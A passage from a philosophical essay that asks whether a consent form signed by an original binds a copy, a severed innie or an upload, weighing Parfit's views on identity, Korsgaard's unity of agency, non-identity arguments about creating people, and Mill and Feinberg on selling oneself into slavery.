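On a broader psychological test, Helly might simply be Helena with severe amnesia. Brown says it is common to think people survive even total amnesia. But a shared temperament may not be the right kind of link for consent. Identical twins can be equally stubborn, but neither can consent for the other. Helly would have a better reason to regard the form as hers if she remembered what it said and why she had accepted it, but the chip removes those memories.

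The shared body matters more, because even if Helly is someone else, Helena presumably has some say over her own hands and health, and can let Lumon take risks with them. But that doesn't give her the power to let Lumon punish Helly.

### How the theories divide the cases

The memory test that helps Helly counts against the copy's claim to be someone else. According to Locke, whoever can recall a past action with the same consciousness they had at the time is the person who did it, and the copy has a perfect memory of signing. In the passage about the day and night men, he also says that one consciousness acting "by intervals" in two bodies would be one person, as a man is the same in two sets of clothes. This fits the first sixteen Mickeys, who live one at a time. It doesn't settle whether the woman and her copy are one person when both are awake.

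The table shows who counts as the person who signed on each theory.

| Theory | Helly, the innie | Greta's copy, whose original is alive | David Kim's upload, whose original died in the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily, including animalism | The signer | Someone else | Someone else |
| Memory, with branching allowed | Someone else | The signer | The signer |
| Memory, with branching forbidden | Someone else | Someone else | The signer |
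| Closest continuer | The signer, if close enough to Helena | Someone else | The signer, if close enough to David |

Nozick's theory probably favours Lumon. Nobody else is continuing Helena while Helly is at work, so Helly only has to be close enough to Helena to count as her.

None of these theories makes all three the signer or all three someone else. So nobody can use one theory to condemn Lumon, Greta and Logorhythms together for relying on another person's consent, or to excuse them all because the signer agreed. Someone who calls Greta's copy a stranger because it has no body, and Helly a stranger because she has no memories, is using a different test for each.

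They could combine the tests and say that a person continues only if both the body and the memories do. Helly, Greta's copy and David's upload would then all be someone else. But so would a patient who woke up with total amnesia after an accident, and he would no longer owe the mortgage he took out before it.

### How a close copy differs from a stranger

A defender of the company could accept that the copy is a different person but still object to comparing it with a neighbour or a twin, because the woman knows the copy's mind from the inside, as she knows nobody else's. When the copy wakes, it has her values, her plans and her reasons for signing. Parfit's replica similarly loves Parfit's wife, promises to help care for his children, and intends to finish the book he is writing. Parfit admits that the replica can finish it as well as he could.

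This closeness makes the woman's wishes good evidence of what the copy will want. Nobody can ask the copy anything until the company starts it, and she is the best person to say how it would like to wake up, how soon it would want to hear the truth, and which tasks it would hate. If she had refused to let the company run a copy, that would be a strong reason to expect the copy to object too.

But knowing what someone would agree to is different from having their agreement. A man may know exactly what his wife will order at a restaurant, but she can still order something else. The original woman's wishes are also less useful as evidence once the copy can speak for itself. On Friday the copy knows everything she knew when she signed, and also what it is like to wake up at the desk. Its refusal is even some evidence that she would have refused on Monday if she had understood what she was agreeing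 to.

A close resemblance also helps less when the circumstances are very different. Knowing Simon's views on medical research, for instance, does little to help us predict whether he would agree to live in a corpse at the bottom of the Atlantic. Helena had less evidence than the woman at the clinic because, although she shared Helly's temperament, she couldn't pass on her own reasons for signing.

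The copy might still feel bound by the form, because it remembers signing in good faith. It might even decide to do the filing for that reason, although the woman has kept the fee. The company would then be relying on the copy's decision on Friday, and would have to stop if the copy changed its mind.

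## The view that identity is not what matters

The company and the copy have both assumed so far that the consent form binds the copy only if the copy is the person who signed it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues that identity matters much less than people suppose, because someone could have everything worth wanting in survival without being identical to anyone in the future. If he is right, the company and the copy may be disagreeing only about how to describe the copy, and the form's authority has to come from something other than identity.

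### "My Division"

Parfit's main case, "My Division", is the operation that produces Lefty and Righty. In his version, he is one of three identical triplets, and each of his brothers' bodies receives half of Parfit's brain. Each man wakes up believing he is Derek Parfit.

Parfit might have survived as Lefty, as Righty, as both, or as neither. The halves are exactly alike, so there is no reason to pick one man over the other. If he is both, then two men who live on opposite sides of the world, forget each other's faces and later meet for a game of tennis are one man playing against himself. Parfit calls Lewis's version of this answer elegant, but thinks it distorts the concept of a person too much. The remaining answer is "neither", but he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure.

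His answer is that neither man is Parfit, and that this is hardly bad news. Someone who dreaded division as a kind of death would be like a patient who refused a drug that doubled their years of life because they thought that taking it would kill them. What Parfit has with each man is *relation R*, meaning psychological connectedness, psychological continuity, or both. Personal identity (PI) is this relation plus uniqueness (U), the fact that only one successor has it:

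PI = R + U

If Parfit divided into two people, his relation to the first would be the same whether or not the second woke up. Uniqueness therefore can't add much value, and nearly everything that matters must be in relation R, which is psychological connectedness and continuity. Parfit (1993) later restated the argument more briefly, starting from the claims that identity is a one-to-one relation and that what matters in survival need not be one-to-one.

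A scan differs from this operation because each of the two men has half of the original brain, while the copy has none of it. The difference is unimportant to Parfit, since he thinks R matters whatever causes it. Others who share his general approach think R matters only if its cause is reliable, or only if its cause is the normal one. Even a scanner that never fails is not the normal cause of anyone's memories, so someone who requires the normal cause could accept the whole argument about division and still deny that the woman's relation to her copy contains what matters.

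The argument also concerns what a person has reason to hope for, whereas consent concerns what other people may do. Parfit comes closest to the woman's situation when he wonders whether dividing could help someone torn between an unpleasant duty and a tempting desire. Before the operation, this person could form what Parfit calls *quasi-intentions*, intentions about what each successor will do, such as that one will roam the world and the other will stay at home. Both successors inherit these plans and will carry them out unless they change their minds. But the one assigned the duty also inherits the desire. "Why should he be the one to do my unpleasant duty?" Parfit asks. The best he can suggest is that if only one of them can satisfy the desire, such as by eloping with someone who wants a single companion, the other might grudgingly do the duty.

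On Friday the copy could ask the same question about the filing. It has inherited the woman's plan to have a copy do the work and her wish to go home, and it is as closely related to her as the woman who went home.

Money may not settle the matter either. Parfit imagines that he enjoyed years of luxury before dividing, and asks whether Lefty may fairly receive less afterwards to make up for it. He thinks people can reasonably accept or reject the objection that Lefty never had those years and only seems to remember them. If the company had paid the woman a year early and she had spent the money on travel, the copy would remember the trip, and it would be debatable whether the copy had been paid. But she took her fee home after the scan, so the copy doesn't even remember enjoying the money.

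### Authority that fades

If identity doesn't extend the woman's authority to the copy, perhaps connectedness does. Continuity alone seems too weak. Parfit imagines people who reproduce by dividing, like amoebae. An unbroken chain of memories and intentions runs from the first, Eve, to the fiftieth, Quinquagesima. But Quinquagesima inherits from Eve only general knowledge and abilities, such as how to speak or swim, and nothing that distinguishes Eve from her neighbours. It would be strange if a form Eve signed could bind Quinquagesima.

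Connectedness, by contrast, comes in degrees, and Parfit thinks that some of our moral claims on people should too. If a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty, he may no longer deserve punishment. Parfit finds it plausible that commitments also weaken as connectedness does.

In *Personal Identity and Self-Regarding Choice in Medical Ethics*, White (2020) gives a reason, independent of any theory of identity, to treat consent similarly. Borrowing from T. M. Scanlon, White distinguishes three reasons why people value making their own choices. They usually know best what will suit them. A choice can also express their tastes or values, as when someone picks a present for their spouse. And it is demeaning for an adult not to be allowed to choose. The first two reasons lose force if the person who lives with a decision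 no longer thinks or feels much like the person who made it. The third keeps its force, but the copy can appeal to it too, since someone else is deciding for the copy.

An hour after the company starts the copy, it is about as closely connected to the woman who signed on Monday as the woman at home is. It has her values, her sense of humour and her plans for the weekend. If connectedness gives her authority over the copy, that authority is at its greatest at this point.

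Parfit says that his connections to himself next year may not be much weaker than his connections to himself tomorrow, but the copy hasn't had an ordinary year. The weekend it expected never came, and it has given up most of the plans it woke with. It may care intensely about things the woman never thought about, such as how long the company leaves it paused, so she is now a rather poor judge of what would suit it.

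After fifty subjective years, the copy may have spent longer filing than the woman had lived when she signed. It remembers signing the form only faintly, if at all. On this measure, she has almost no authority left over it. She could lose that authority quickly, since fifty subjective years take three seconds at the speed the police chose for Joe's copy in "White Christmas".

The measure has a loophole. If authority fades as the copy changes, the company can delete the copy every hour and start again from the same file. Each new copy would be as close to the signer as possible, so her consent would never lose its authority. It is hard to believe that deleting workers before they have time to change could improve a company's moral position.

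A more basic difficulty is that connectedness supports the copy's refusal as much as the woman's signature. If the two are close enough after an hour for her to agree on the copy's behalf, the copy seems equally entitled to exercise her right to withdraw. After fifty years, neither one's choice is good evidence of what the other would want. So there is no time when her consent is strong but the copy's refusal carries no weight.

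In *Severance*, the psychological connection between Helena and Helly is weak from the start. Most of what Helly retains after the chip is implanted is the same as what Quinquagesima inherits from Eve in Parfit's example. But Helly also keeps Helena's stubbornness, and Parfit gives character a lot of weight. He would rather lose his memory than have surgery that gave him a different and obnoxious personality.

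Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, apply Parfit's scale to simulations of real people. The scale runs from a replica that carries everything about someone's psychology, and so extends that person almost completely, to one that carries only a "sliver" of them. They also describe "zombie" replicas, which use information about a person's beliefs and tastes to act as the person would, but experience nothing. They don't settle whether a zombie replica can carry even a sliver, because they leave open whether psychological connectedness requires consciousness.

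Strasser helped to build DigiDan, the chatbot that imitated Daniel Dennett. Dennett agreed on the condition that no third party would have access to it and that it would not outlive him, and its makers deleted it after his death. If authority over a copy grew with connectedness to it, Dennett would have had much less authority over DigiDan than the woman has over her copy, since the chatbot contained at most a small part of him. That seems backwards. Dennett could set whatever terms he liked because nobody inside DigiDan could mind. A full copy has everything in the woman's mind, including whatever makes it wrong to keep her at a desk against her will.

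### Doing to yourself what you may not do to others

Parfit has another argument that helps the copy more directly. A boy starts smoking, knowing that it may make him suffer terribly in fifty years and hardly caring. Parfit thinks it can be rational to care less about a future self to whom one is less connected, so he doesn't think we can always call this irrational, but he does call it wrong. The boy thinks of the old man he will become much as he thinks of his friends' elderly parents. Future selves, like future generations, have no vote and can't defend themselves. So Parfit concludes that if it would be wrong to treat someone else in a certain way, it is also wrong to treat one's own future self that way, and that others may sometimes be right to stop us by force.

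This rule gives the copy strong protection. The woman may not sign a stranger up for endless clerical work, so she may not sign up her copy either, however close to her it is. She also can't reply that what she does to herself is her own business. Parfit objects to great harm done for no good reason, so the rule still allows ordinary sacrifices, such as taking a dull job for a year to pay off a debt.

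Some evidence suggests that people already treat their future selves rather like strangers. In a 2008 experiment described in Nautilus, the Princeton psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues Olivola and Kennedy told college students that they needed volunteers to drink a mixture of ketchup and soy sauce for a study of disgust. The more the volunteers drank, the more science would benefit. Students who would drink it that day agreed to two tablespoons. Students deciding for themselves the following semester, or for other students, agreed to half a cup on average, four times as much.

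Fading connectedness may partly explain why we neglect the distant future. Chicago Booth's *What Your Future Self Can Teach You* uses Parfit's idea to explain why people value $100 tomorrow more than $100 in ten years, since the person who receives it tomorrow will share more of their current beliefs, values and goals. But fading connectedness does little to justify the students' choices, because a student will be nearly the same person next semester. They seem to have found it easier to accept disgust that they wouldn't feel soon. The woman may find it just as easy on Monday, even though the copy will have her exact mind.

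One experiment with a nasty drink is weak evidence of how people would decide about years of work. Burum and Gilbert tested a similar kind of choice in related studies, though not as a replication. The Templeton Foundation reports that people who expected a disgusting drink and people who expected a delicious one left equal amounts of unpleasant work for later, while those who didn't know which drink they would get left more. Gilbert hadn't expected this result, called it preliminary, and wanted to understand it before publishing. If it holds up, vague consent forms are a problem, because the less a company tells people about what their copies will face, the more work they may agree to leave to those copies.

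### The Russian's wife

In another of Parfit's cases, the earlier self's wishes seem to take priority over the later self's. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away, and which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of her husband as "his corrupted later self".

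In middle age he does ask, and Parfit thinks his wife could plausibly refuse. She made her promise to the young man she loved, and the middle-aged man can't release her from it, just as a widow's second husband couldn't release her from a promise she made to her first.

The company would like to be in the wife's position. Like her, it holds a document from an earlier self, and a later self is begging it to give way. On this reading, the consent form was meant to guard against the copy's change of heart. The smoking case supports the opposite conclusion, because there the later self needs protection from the earlier one. People face much the same choice when they disagree about whether to follow an advance directive that a patient with dementia now resists.

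Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that two parts of Parfit's story conflict. The wife remains bound by her promise because only the self who received it can release her. But the same reasoning implies that one self can't commit another. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away the older man's inheritance, and if he is the same self, he can release his wife. Parfit acknowledges part of the problem, granting that a person may be unable to bind anyone but their present self. Beck adds that the wife has also aged twenty years, so she may no longer be the self who promised. And if her young husband has ceased to exist, she may be his widow, in which case the document no longer requires her consent.

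Beck's dilemma applies equally to the copy. If the copy is too distinct from the signer to speak for her, she couldn't bind it either. If it is close enough for her to bind it, it can also revoke her consent.

Someone can side with the Russian's wife without siding with the company. The wife made a promise, and breaking it would betray someone. The woman at the clinic gave the company a permission, which it is free not to use. The company would betray nobody by letting the copy stop, and at worst the woman might have to return some of her fee. The young Russian also gave away only land. A landowner may leave his estate to the peasants instead of his nephew, but he may not commit his nephew to fifty years of filing work.

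Parfit also describes a more ordinary rule, which most people accept, that a later decision overrides an earlier one when nothing is clouding anyone's judgement. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat. By that rule, the copy's refusal on Friday overrides the signature from Monday, unless the shock of waking up has left the copy unable to think clearly. That might well be true on Friday morning, but the company could hardly claim it a month later.

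### Having one life to lead

Parfit looks for authority in the links between earlier and later mental states, but the philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks it lies elsewhere. In her 1989 reply to Parfit, *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, she grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes her the same subject of experience as the person who will have her body next year. She argues that she still has practical reasons to regard that person as the same agent.

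Korsgaard starts with the need to act as one person at any given moment. You have many conflicting desires but only one body to act with. If the two halves of your brain sent opposite signals to your legs, you would go nowhere. Something has to settle the conflict, and when you deliberate, you think of yourself as the one who settles it. You also need this unity over time, because careers, friendships and even a course of exercise take longer than a moment. Whoever has your body today needs the cooperation of whoever has it next year. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the common view that people lead one life because they are one person.

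She compares a person to a state. A group of people with a shared history is a nation, and it becomes a state only when it adopts a way of making decisions that its members treat as binding. This explains why the woman's Monday self can commit her Friday self to a dentist's appointment, since her teeth will suffer unless the two selves cooperate.

The woman and her copy don't have to cooperate in this way. They act separately from the first moment, so she can go home while it puts down the filing, without either interfering with the other. If a person's authority over their future comes from having to act as one agent, hers never extends to the copy, rather than fading over fifty years. Korsgaard's own remarks support this. She accepts that "series-persons", whom Thomas Nagel imagined being replaced by a fresh replica every year, would count as persons, because each could carry on a single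 life. That covers the first sixteen Mickeys. But she denies that several copies existing at once would make up one person, since they "would not necessarily lead a common life".

The company could point out that Korsgaard also recognises larger agents, such as corporations, and that two people can act as one if they communicate. Perhaps the woman and her copy form a small partnership in which one does the filing and the other collects the pay. But a partnership needs a way of settling disputes that both partners accept, and this one would end as soon as the copy stopped taking part.

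Korsgaard also distinguishes changes people make to themselves from those others impose on them. Someone who takes a drug to overcome cowardice can become very different and still be the same person, because the change was their own doing. The woman chose the scan, so the company could say that the copy's new life is her doing too. But she didn't choose what the company does afterwards to make the copy compliant. Similarly, Matt broke Greta's copy with months of solitude, and that change was neither Greta's doing nor the copy's.

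Anomaly (2008) argues in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* that Kantian replies to Parfit of this general kind fail. Korsgaard's account does at least explain, as connectedness can't, why the woman's authority over her Friday self should survive a change of mood but not extend to an exact duplicate in another building.

Her account looks more promising for Lumon, because Helena and Helly share a body and do have to cooperate. But it requires them to work out their conflicts, and Lumon does everything it can to prevent that. Patients whose brain halves have been surgically separated learn to coordinate the halves in other ways. When one half turns the neck to look at something, for example, the other feels the tug and looks too. Helly tries something similar with her note, but the detectors in the lift catch it. The closest any pair in *Severance* comes to deliberating together is when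 Mark and his innie exchange camcorder messages in the cabin, and his innie walks out without agreeing.

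## Whether a person may agree on behalf of someone they create

A mother can agree to her baby's vaccination even though she and the baby are different people. If the copy is a new person too, the company could argue that the woman agreed on the copy's behalf, as a parent would, instead of arguing about who signed the form on Monday.

But a baby who needs a vaccination already exists, and the mother can ask what would be good for it. On Monday, the woman was deciding whether her copy would exist at all, as well as how it would live, so the company also has to defend her decision to create someone for this purpose.

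### Davis on creating an innie

In *Severed Minds*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Jeremy Davis argues that severance is wrong because of the life it gives the innie. He takes the innie and the outie to be different people because, although they share a body, they don't share memories, desires or relationships. The outie is therefore creating someone, not just choosing what to do with their own body. Davis finds it intuitively compelling that it is wrong to create people whose lives will lack autonomy and not be worth living. Ordinary parents easily satisfy this principle, because they can expect their children to grow up and run their own lives.

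Innies never get to run their own lives. They control almost nothing about their work and can't leave it, and the outie gets the benefits, so Davis calls the innie a kind of slave. He admits that Irving and Dylan often seem happy. But on objectivist theories of well-being, some things make a life go well or badly however the person feels about them, and an innie has no leisure, no projects outside the office and no relationship that would continue if the outie resigned. He thinks these faults come from the procedure itself, so a kinder employer than Lumon couldn't remove them.

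If Davis is right, better disclosure would not help. The outie's agreement would be like two people agreeing to rob a third, which isn't acceptable just because both understood the plan.

However, Davis's principle rules out only lives that both lack autonomy and aren't worth living. Innies clearly lack autonomy, but their lives may be worth living. Davis says nobody would wish for an innie's life, but many lives that people wouldn't wish for are still worth living. He was also writing after only the first season, and by the end of the second Helly has a life she wants to keep. He leaves open whether outies should resign on behalf of innies who haven't asked them to, since resigning would kill an innocent person without their consent.

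### A copy that would not otherwise exist

If a copy's life is worth living, even with the filing it has to do, the woman has a defence. She can tell the copy that it would never have existed if she had refused to sign. Signing left the copy no worse off than refusing would have, so she seems to have harmed nobody.

This is the *non-identity argument*, which philosophers usually discuss in connection with children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that a couple who wait a few months to conceive will almost certainly have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Parfit's example is a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. Most people think she should wait, but if she did, she would have a different child rather than give this one a better start. The argument also depends on the assumption, in Parfit's words, that "what is bad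 must be bad for someone".

Courts have used this reasoning against real claimants. In "wrongful life" suits, a child with a serious genetic disorder claims that doctors negligently failed to warn the parents of the risk or to test for it properly. Most courts have rejected these claims, because with better care the parents would have had a different child.

The argument justifies less for copies than it seems to. A child with a genetic disorder could not have existed without the disorder, but the copy could have existed without doing the filing. Once the company has the scan, it can start the same mind at a desk or in a landscape like the ARK's. The company could reply that it would never have paid for a scan without the prospect of free labour, but that explains only why the copy exists, not why it has to keep working. The argument is therefore more useful to the woman, who made one decision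 on Monday, than to the company, which decides every morning whether to keep the copy at its desk. It is also less useful to her if she can free the copy with a phone call and doesn't.

A few philosophers accept that creating someone with a hard but worthwhile life is not wrong. David Boonin thinks we condemn it by mistake, because people whose lives go badly have usually been made worse off by somebody, and we forget that this case is an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers have kept this distinction in mind since Parfit and still find the choices wrong. David Heyd thinks that comparing a person's existence with their non-existence makes no sense, so a decision to create someone can't wrong them, however terrible their life. He places such decisions outside ordinary ethics rather than calling them permissible. Even if Heyd is right about the decision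 to create a copy, ordinary ethics applies to what the company does once the copy exists.

### Kavka's slave child

The closest published parallel to the woman's contract is a case that the philosopher Gregory Kavka described in 1982. A wealthy man offers a couple who want a yacht $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave. They sign a contract that nobody can undo. Kazez (2010), in *The Ethics of Procreation*, retells the case with a fairly enlightened master, so that the slave would insist, if asked, that his life was worth living. If the couple had turned down the money and had a child anyway, they would almost certainly have had a different child. So the contract has not made this one worse off, but it still seems outrageous. Selling a child is wrong in itself, but the puzzle is why it was also wrong to create him.

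Kavka's first answer is that the boy's life, though worth living, falls below a minimum that everyone's life ought to reach. His second is that the parents demanded too much from him in return for life. They did nothing to earn their control over whether he would live, and they used it to take his freedom in exchange for existence. *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation* (Rendall 2011) develops this second answer and compares the parents to someone who finds water in a drought and sells it at an extortionate price. Thirsty people would pay and be better off, but the price would still be unfair. Similarly, a doctor who overcharges for a life-saving operation exploits the patient, even though the patient gains more from the operation than the doctor does.

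The charge of exploitation fits Greta very well. She created her copy and took all of its time in return, so that someone would make her toast properly. The charge also fits the woman at the clinic, who kept the fee. It would have fit her less well if she had assigned the fee to the copy and insisted on short hours and an end date for the work.

Exploitation can also explain smaller wrongs, which leave a life well above any reasonable minimum. In another of Kavka's cases, a woman about to have sex takes a pill that increases her pleasure but causes a mild birth defect. Rendall supposes the defect is a missing thumb. People can live perfectly good lives without a thumb, but he thinks the mother has taken more than her share. A company that left out a copy's sense of smell to save on computing costs would face the same complaint, even if it otherwise treated the copy well.

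Kavka allowed that the boy might have accepted the deal if his parents could have bargained with him before he existed. With a copy, this bargain almost seems to have taken place, because the copy would wake up with the mind of the woman who signed. But she expected to go home with the money, and wasn't choosing between filing and never existing. On Kavka's view, even a real agreement under that kind of pressure would not show that the terms were fair.

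### Rights and responsibilities

The philosopher James Woodward offers a rival explanation, that the couple violate the child's right not to be born a slave. Someone can violate a right without leaving its holder worse off. In Woodward's example, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The airline still wronged the man, even though its refusal saved his life.

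Parfit answered that people who are glad to be alive would waive any right that stood in the way of their existence. He compared them to an unconscious patient whose arm a surgeon has to amputate to save the patient's life. The surgeon doesn't violate the patient's rights, because the patient would agree. Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, object that being glad about something afterwards shows only that you are better off, not that you consented to it. Suppose a plastic surgeon anaesthetises a sleeping woman and improves her looks without asking. She may agree that she is better off, but he has still wronged her. A copy could likewise be glad to exist and still complain about what the company created it to do.

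The rights explanation may imply that too many people acted wrongly, though. Enslaved people had children who were certain to be born into slavery, and it seems repugnant to say that these parents violated their children's rights. Kazez requires any solution to imply that the couple with the yacht acted wrongly but the enslaved parents did not. The exploitation explanation meets this requirement, because enslaved parents took no unfair advantage of their children, and the blame falls on the people who enslaved them.

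But exploitation does not easily explain a variant that Kazez adds in the discussion under her post. A couple are visiting a state where everyone born there becomes a slave at eighteen. They want a child and have no contraception with them, so they conceive one there instead of waiting until they get home. They make no money from it and don't mean to use the child for anything, yet they seem to have done something wrong. The equivalent for copying would be a man who, purely out of curiosity, lets a company run his scan, knowing roughly how it treats copies.

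In *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) propose a principle of parental responsibility that applies to both the visitors and the curious man. The principle concerns what reason prospective parents could give for creating a child who is likely to live with pain and severe limitations. A loving parent could not answer only that the child's life won't be bad enough to make it want to die. Greta could tell her copy little more than that, and the curious man could add only that he had wondered what would happen.

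None of these explanations depends on how well informed the couple were, or on how willingly they signed.

### Shiffrin's gold ingots

In 1999 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin challenged the idea that enough good in a life makes up for the harm that comes with it. She imagined a rich man who wants to share his wealth with people on a nearby island but cannot contact them. He drops gold ingots from a plane, and one breaks an islander's arm. The islander is better off overall, since the gold is worth far more than the medical bill. But the man has harmed him, and had no permission to take that risk with the islander's body.

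A rescuer who breaks an unconscious woman's arm while dragging her out of a burning car has done nothing wrong, because breaking it was necessary to prevent something worse. Shiffrin concludes that we may sometimes harm people without their consent to save them from a greater harm, but not merely to give them a benefit.

If the copy is a new person, creating it isn't a rescue, because someone who doesn't exist yet is in no danger. It is more like dropping gold on someone without asking, since the good things in the copy's life come with real burdens. Even a copy that wakes up in sunlight on the ARK has lost the home, the body and perhaps the marriage that it remembers. A destructive scan like David Kim's might count as a rescue, but only if the upload is David.

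Taken strictly, this would forbid all copying, and having children too, since every child will suffer and die without having agreed to it. Shiffrin does not go that far, but she thinks having children is morally more troubling than people usually suppose, and that parents may owe their children something for the burdens of life. A parallel view of copying would permit some of it but hold that whoever makes a copy owes it something. The company has this backwards, because it treats the copy as owing it work in return for having been created.

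Kazez makes a related point about the couple with the yacht, who knowingly cause the bad things in the boy's life. She thinks a life barely worth living is too small a benefit to justify that. One reader objected that this counts the misery twice, because the good in a life worth living already outweighs the bad by definition. Kazez replied with the example of a hypothetical mother who skips her medication and is wildly fun and wildly nasty to her children, so that they end up with slightly more fun than misery. Few people would say that the fun excuses the nastiness. Good does count, she added, but a small surplus isn't enough to justify causing the bad. Her standard is easier to meet than Shiffrin's. It would probably allow the ARK, but it would rule out a copy whose life was only just better than nothing.

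Shiffrin gives four reasons why parents can't rely on the claim that their child would have agreed to be born if asked. Nobody suffers if the child never exists. The harms of a life can be severe. A person can't leave life without great hardship. And the parents' guess about the child's answer isn't based on anything about that particular child.

The fourth reason hardly applies to copies, since the original knows the copy's tastes and fears better than any parent could know a future child's. A company could also weaken the third reason by giving copies a painless way to stop, like the kiosk in the ARK where Simon can choose to deactivate himself. The first two still apply. A copy can also suffer in a way a newborn can't, because it wakes up missing a life it remembers.

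### Tissue donors, committees and guardians

Researchers already face a version of this problem with *brain organoids*, small clusters of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory from stem cells. They often make the stem cells from the skin or blood of a volunteer who has signed a consent form. If an organoid could become conscious, it is unclear how much that form would permit.

The ethical literature mostly treats the donor's consent as protecting the donor. Some people would mind if a laboratory grew brain tissue with their DNA, so researchers have good reason to tell them. In 2018, the legal scholar Nita Farahany and a group of scientists and ethicists set out open questions about such research in *Nature*, and listed donors' consent separately from the question of who should be responsible for the tissue. In 2019, the bioethicists Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu proposed limits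 on research with organoids that might be conscious. Researchers would have to show that the expected benefits justified any harm to the organoid, and that they caused no more harm than necessary. These limits resemble the rules for animal experiments and apply even if the donor has consented.

An organoid has its donor's genes but not their memories or wishes, so the donor has no special knowledge of what would be good for it. The woman at the clinic, however, knows a great deal about what would be good for her copy. That would make her a useful adviser to whoever decides for the copy, but not necessarily the right person to decide.

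In *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt proposes that an ethics committee or a guardian could consent for a new digital mind, as parents can consent to experimental treatment for a newborn. Developers would first build the mind's reasoning, feelings and memories as separate modules, which she thinks would not be conscious until they were joined. They would need approval before connecting the modules, at first only partly and for a very short time, much as drug companies begin with tiny doses. If monitoring equipment detected a serious problem, they would put the mind to sleep.

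Rothblatt requires anyone who gives this kind of consent to have the patient's best interests in mind and not to be mainly concerned with the experiment's success. The woman fails this condition because she is paid for work that the copy will do, and Greta fails it more obviously. Similarly, a parent may approve a newborn's operation but may not hire the newborn out and keep the wages.

A committee with nothing to gain could meet the condition, but it would have trouble approving the company's plan. It might agree that a copy should wake up gently and learn the truth early, but it could hardly find that fifty years of filing was in the copy's interests. It is also odd to call the committee's approval "consent" when it comes before the copy exists, because a copy that doesn't exist has no needs, unlike a newborn who needs treatment and can't ask for it. The committee would be more like a safety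 inspector than a guardian, though that is still better than leaving the decision to the company.

Rothblatt also argues that a copy and its original are one person, so the original's request is enough. She compares making a copy to having plastic surgery, which people may choose for themselves even if it makes them almost unrecognisable. If she is right, the committee has nobody else to protect. But then the copy is an adult patient who can refuse further treatment.

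A guardian could not overrule the copy's refusal for long either. Parents decide for their children for years because young children can't decide for themselves, and a guardian who decides for an unconscious patient stops when the patient can think clearly again. The copy has an adult mind from the start, so a guardian could reasonably decide how it is woken, but could decide little else for it once the shock of waking has passed.

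## Whether consent can bind a later self who objects

Suppose the company is right that the copy is the same person as the woman who signed, so the copy did consent on Monday, as it remembers. On Friday it still wants to stop. People change their minds about operations, jobs and marriages, and others usually have to let them, so the company also has to explain why this signer can't.

In Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham tries to prevent his copy from ending its own run. He has spent ten years trying to make a copy of himself that will stay and take part in his research, but the first four all ended their runs within fifteen subjective minutes, using an emergency option that software standards require. The fifth wakes up, realises that he is a copy running on a computer, and tries the same option, but it doesn't work. He finds a letter from the original, who had someone disable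 the option after the scan. The original admits that this "wasn't strictly legal" and trusts that the copy will accept the situation with dignity.

The copy doesn't deny that he agreed to the scan, and he remembers that nobody forced or deceived him. But he also remembers that he would never have agreed without a way out. The original removed that way out after the scan, so even if Lewis is right that a copy is a co-signer, this copy had no part in the decision to remove it.

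The case is harder if Durham disables the option before the scan, so that the copy remembers doing it. He would have a sensible reason, because he expected any copy to go through panic, regret, analysis and acceptance, and he wanted one to reach acceptance. In the novel, the trapped copy takes a long shower, eats breakfast and stands in the sun, and by then he no longer knows whether he wants to leave. His uncertainty is some reason to make a copy wait before it ends its run, but Durham would be disabling the option indefinitely.

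The copy also works out that he agreed so easily because, while preparing for the scan, he took comfort in knowing that one version of him would stay outside with nothing to fear. Most copies in the novel are of people who are very old or dying, and 15% of those copies choose to end their runs after waking. Every copy of a healthy person who was merely curious has also chosen to end its run.

### Selling oneself into slavery

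In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that society should leave adults alone in matters that concern only themselves, but he makes an exception for someone who sells himself as a slave. Mill says we respect a person's voluntary choice partly because it is evidence that they find what they chose desirable, or at least endurable. A servant who is free to leave renews that evidence each day he stays, but a slave cannot leave, so the only evidence of his choice is the sale itself. By selling himself, he also gives up all future use of his liberty, which was the reason for letting him choose.

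This fits the copy well, because on Friday the woman's signature is four-day-old evidence that the filing would be endurable, and the copy's objection is newer evidence that it isn't. Mill thought his reasons applied well beyond slavery. He doubted that any agreements should be wholly irrevocable except those about money, and he cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements to provide personal services should bind people only for a limited time. A form that lets the company use the copy for as long as it likes would not meet Humboldt's condition.

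The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Sneddon quotes, thought the main lesson was that we need to preserve people's liberty to make future choices. But people give up future choices all the time, often for good reasons.

Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, replies to Mill by separating freedom from autonomy. Your freedom depends on how many options are open to you. Your autonomy is your right to decide about your own life, which Feinberg compares to a state's sovereignty over its territory. A state can use its sovereignty to give that sovereignty up. If Canada's parliament voted unanimously to join the United States and other countries prevented it with threats, Canada could complain that they had violated its sovereignty, even though they had preserved its independence. Feinberg thinks a person who is prevented from giving up his freedom can make the same complaint.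 He imagines someone who agrees to become a slave in return for ten million dollars, paid in advance to medical research. Feinberg thinks this person has the right to make the bargain, even if it is foolish, as long as he understands it and nobody has forced him.

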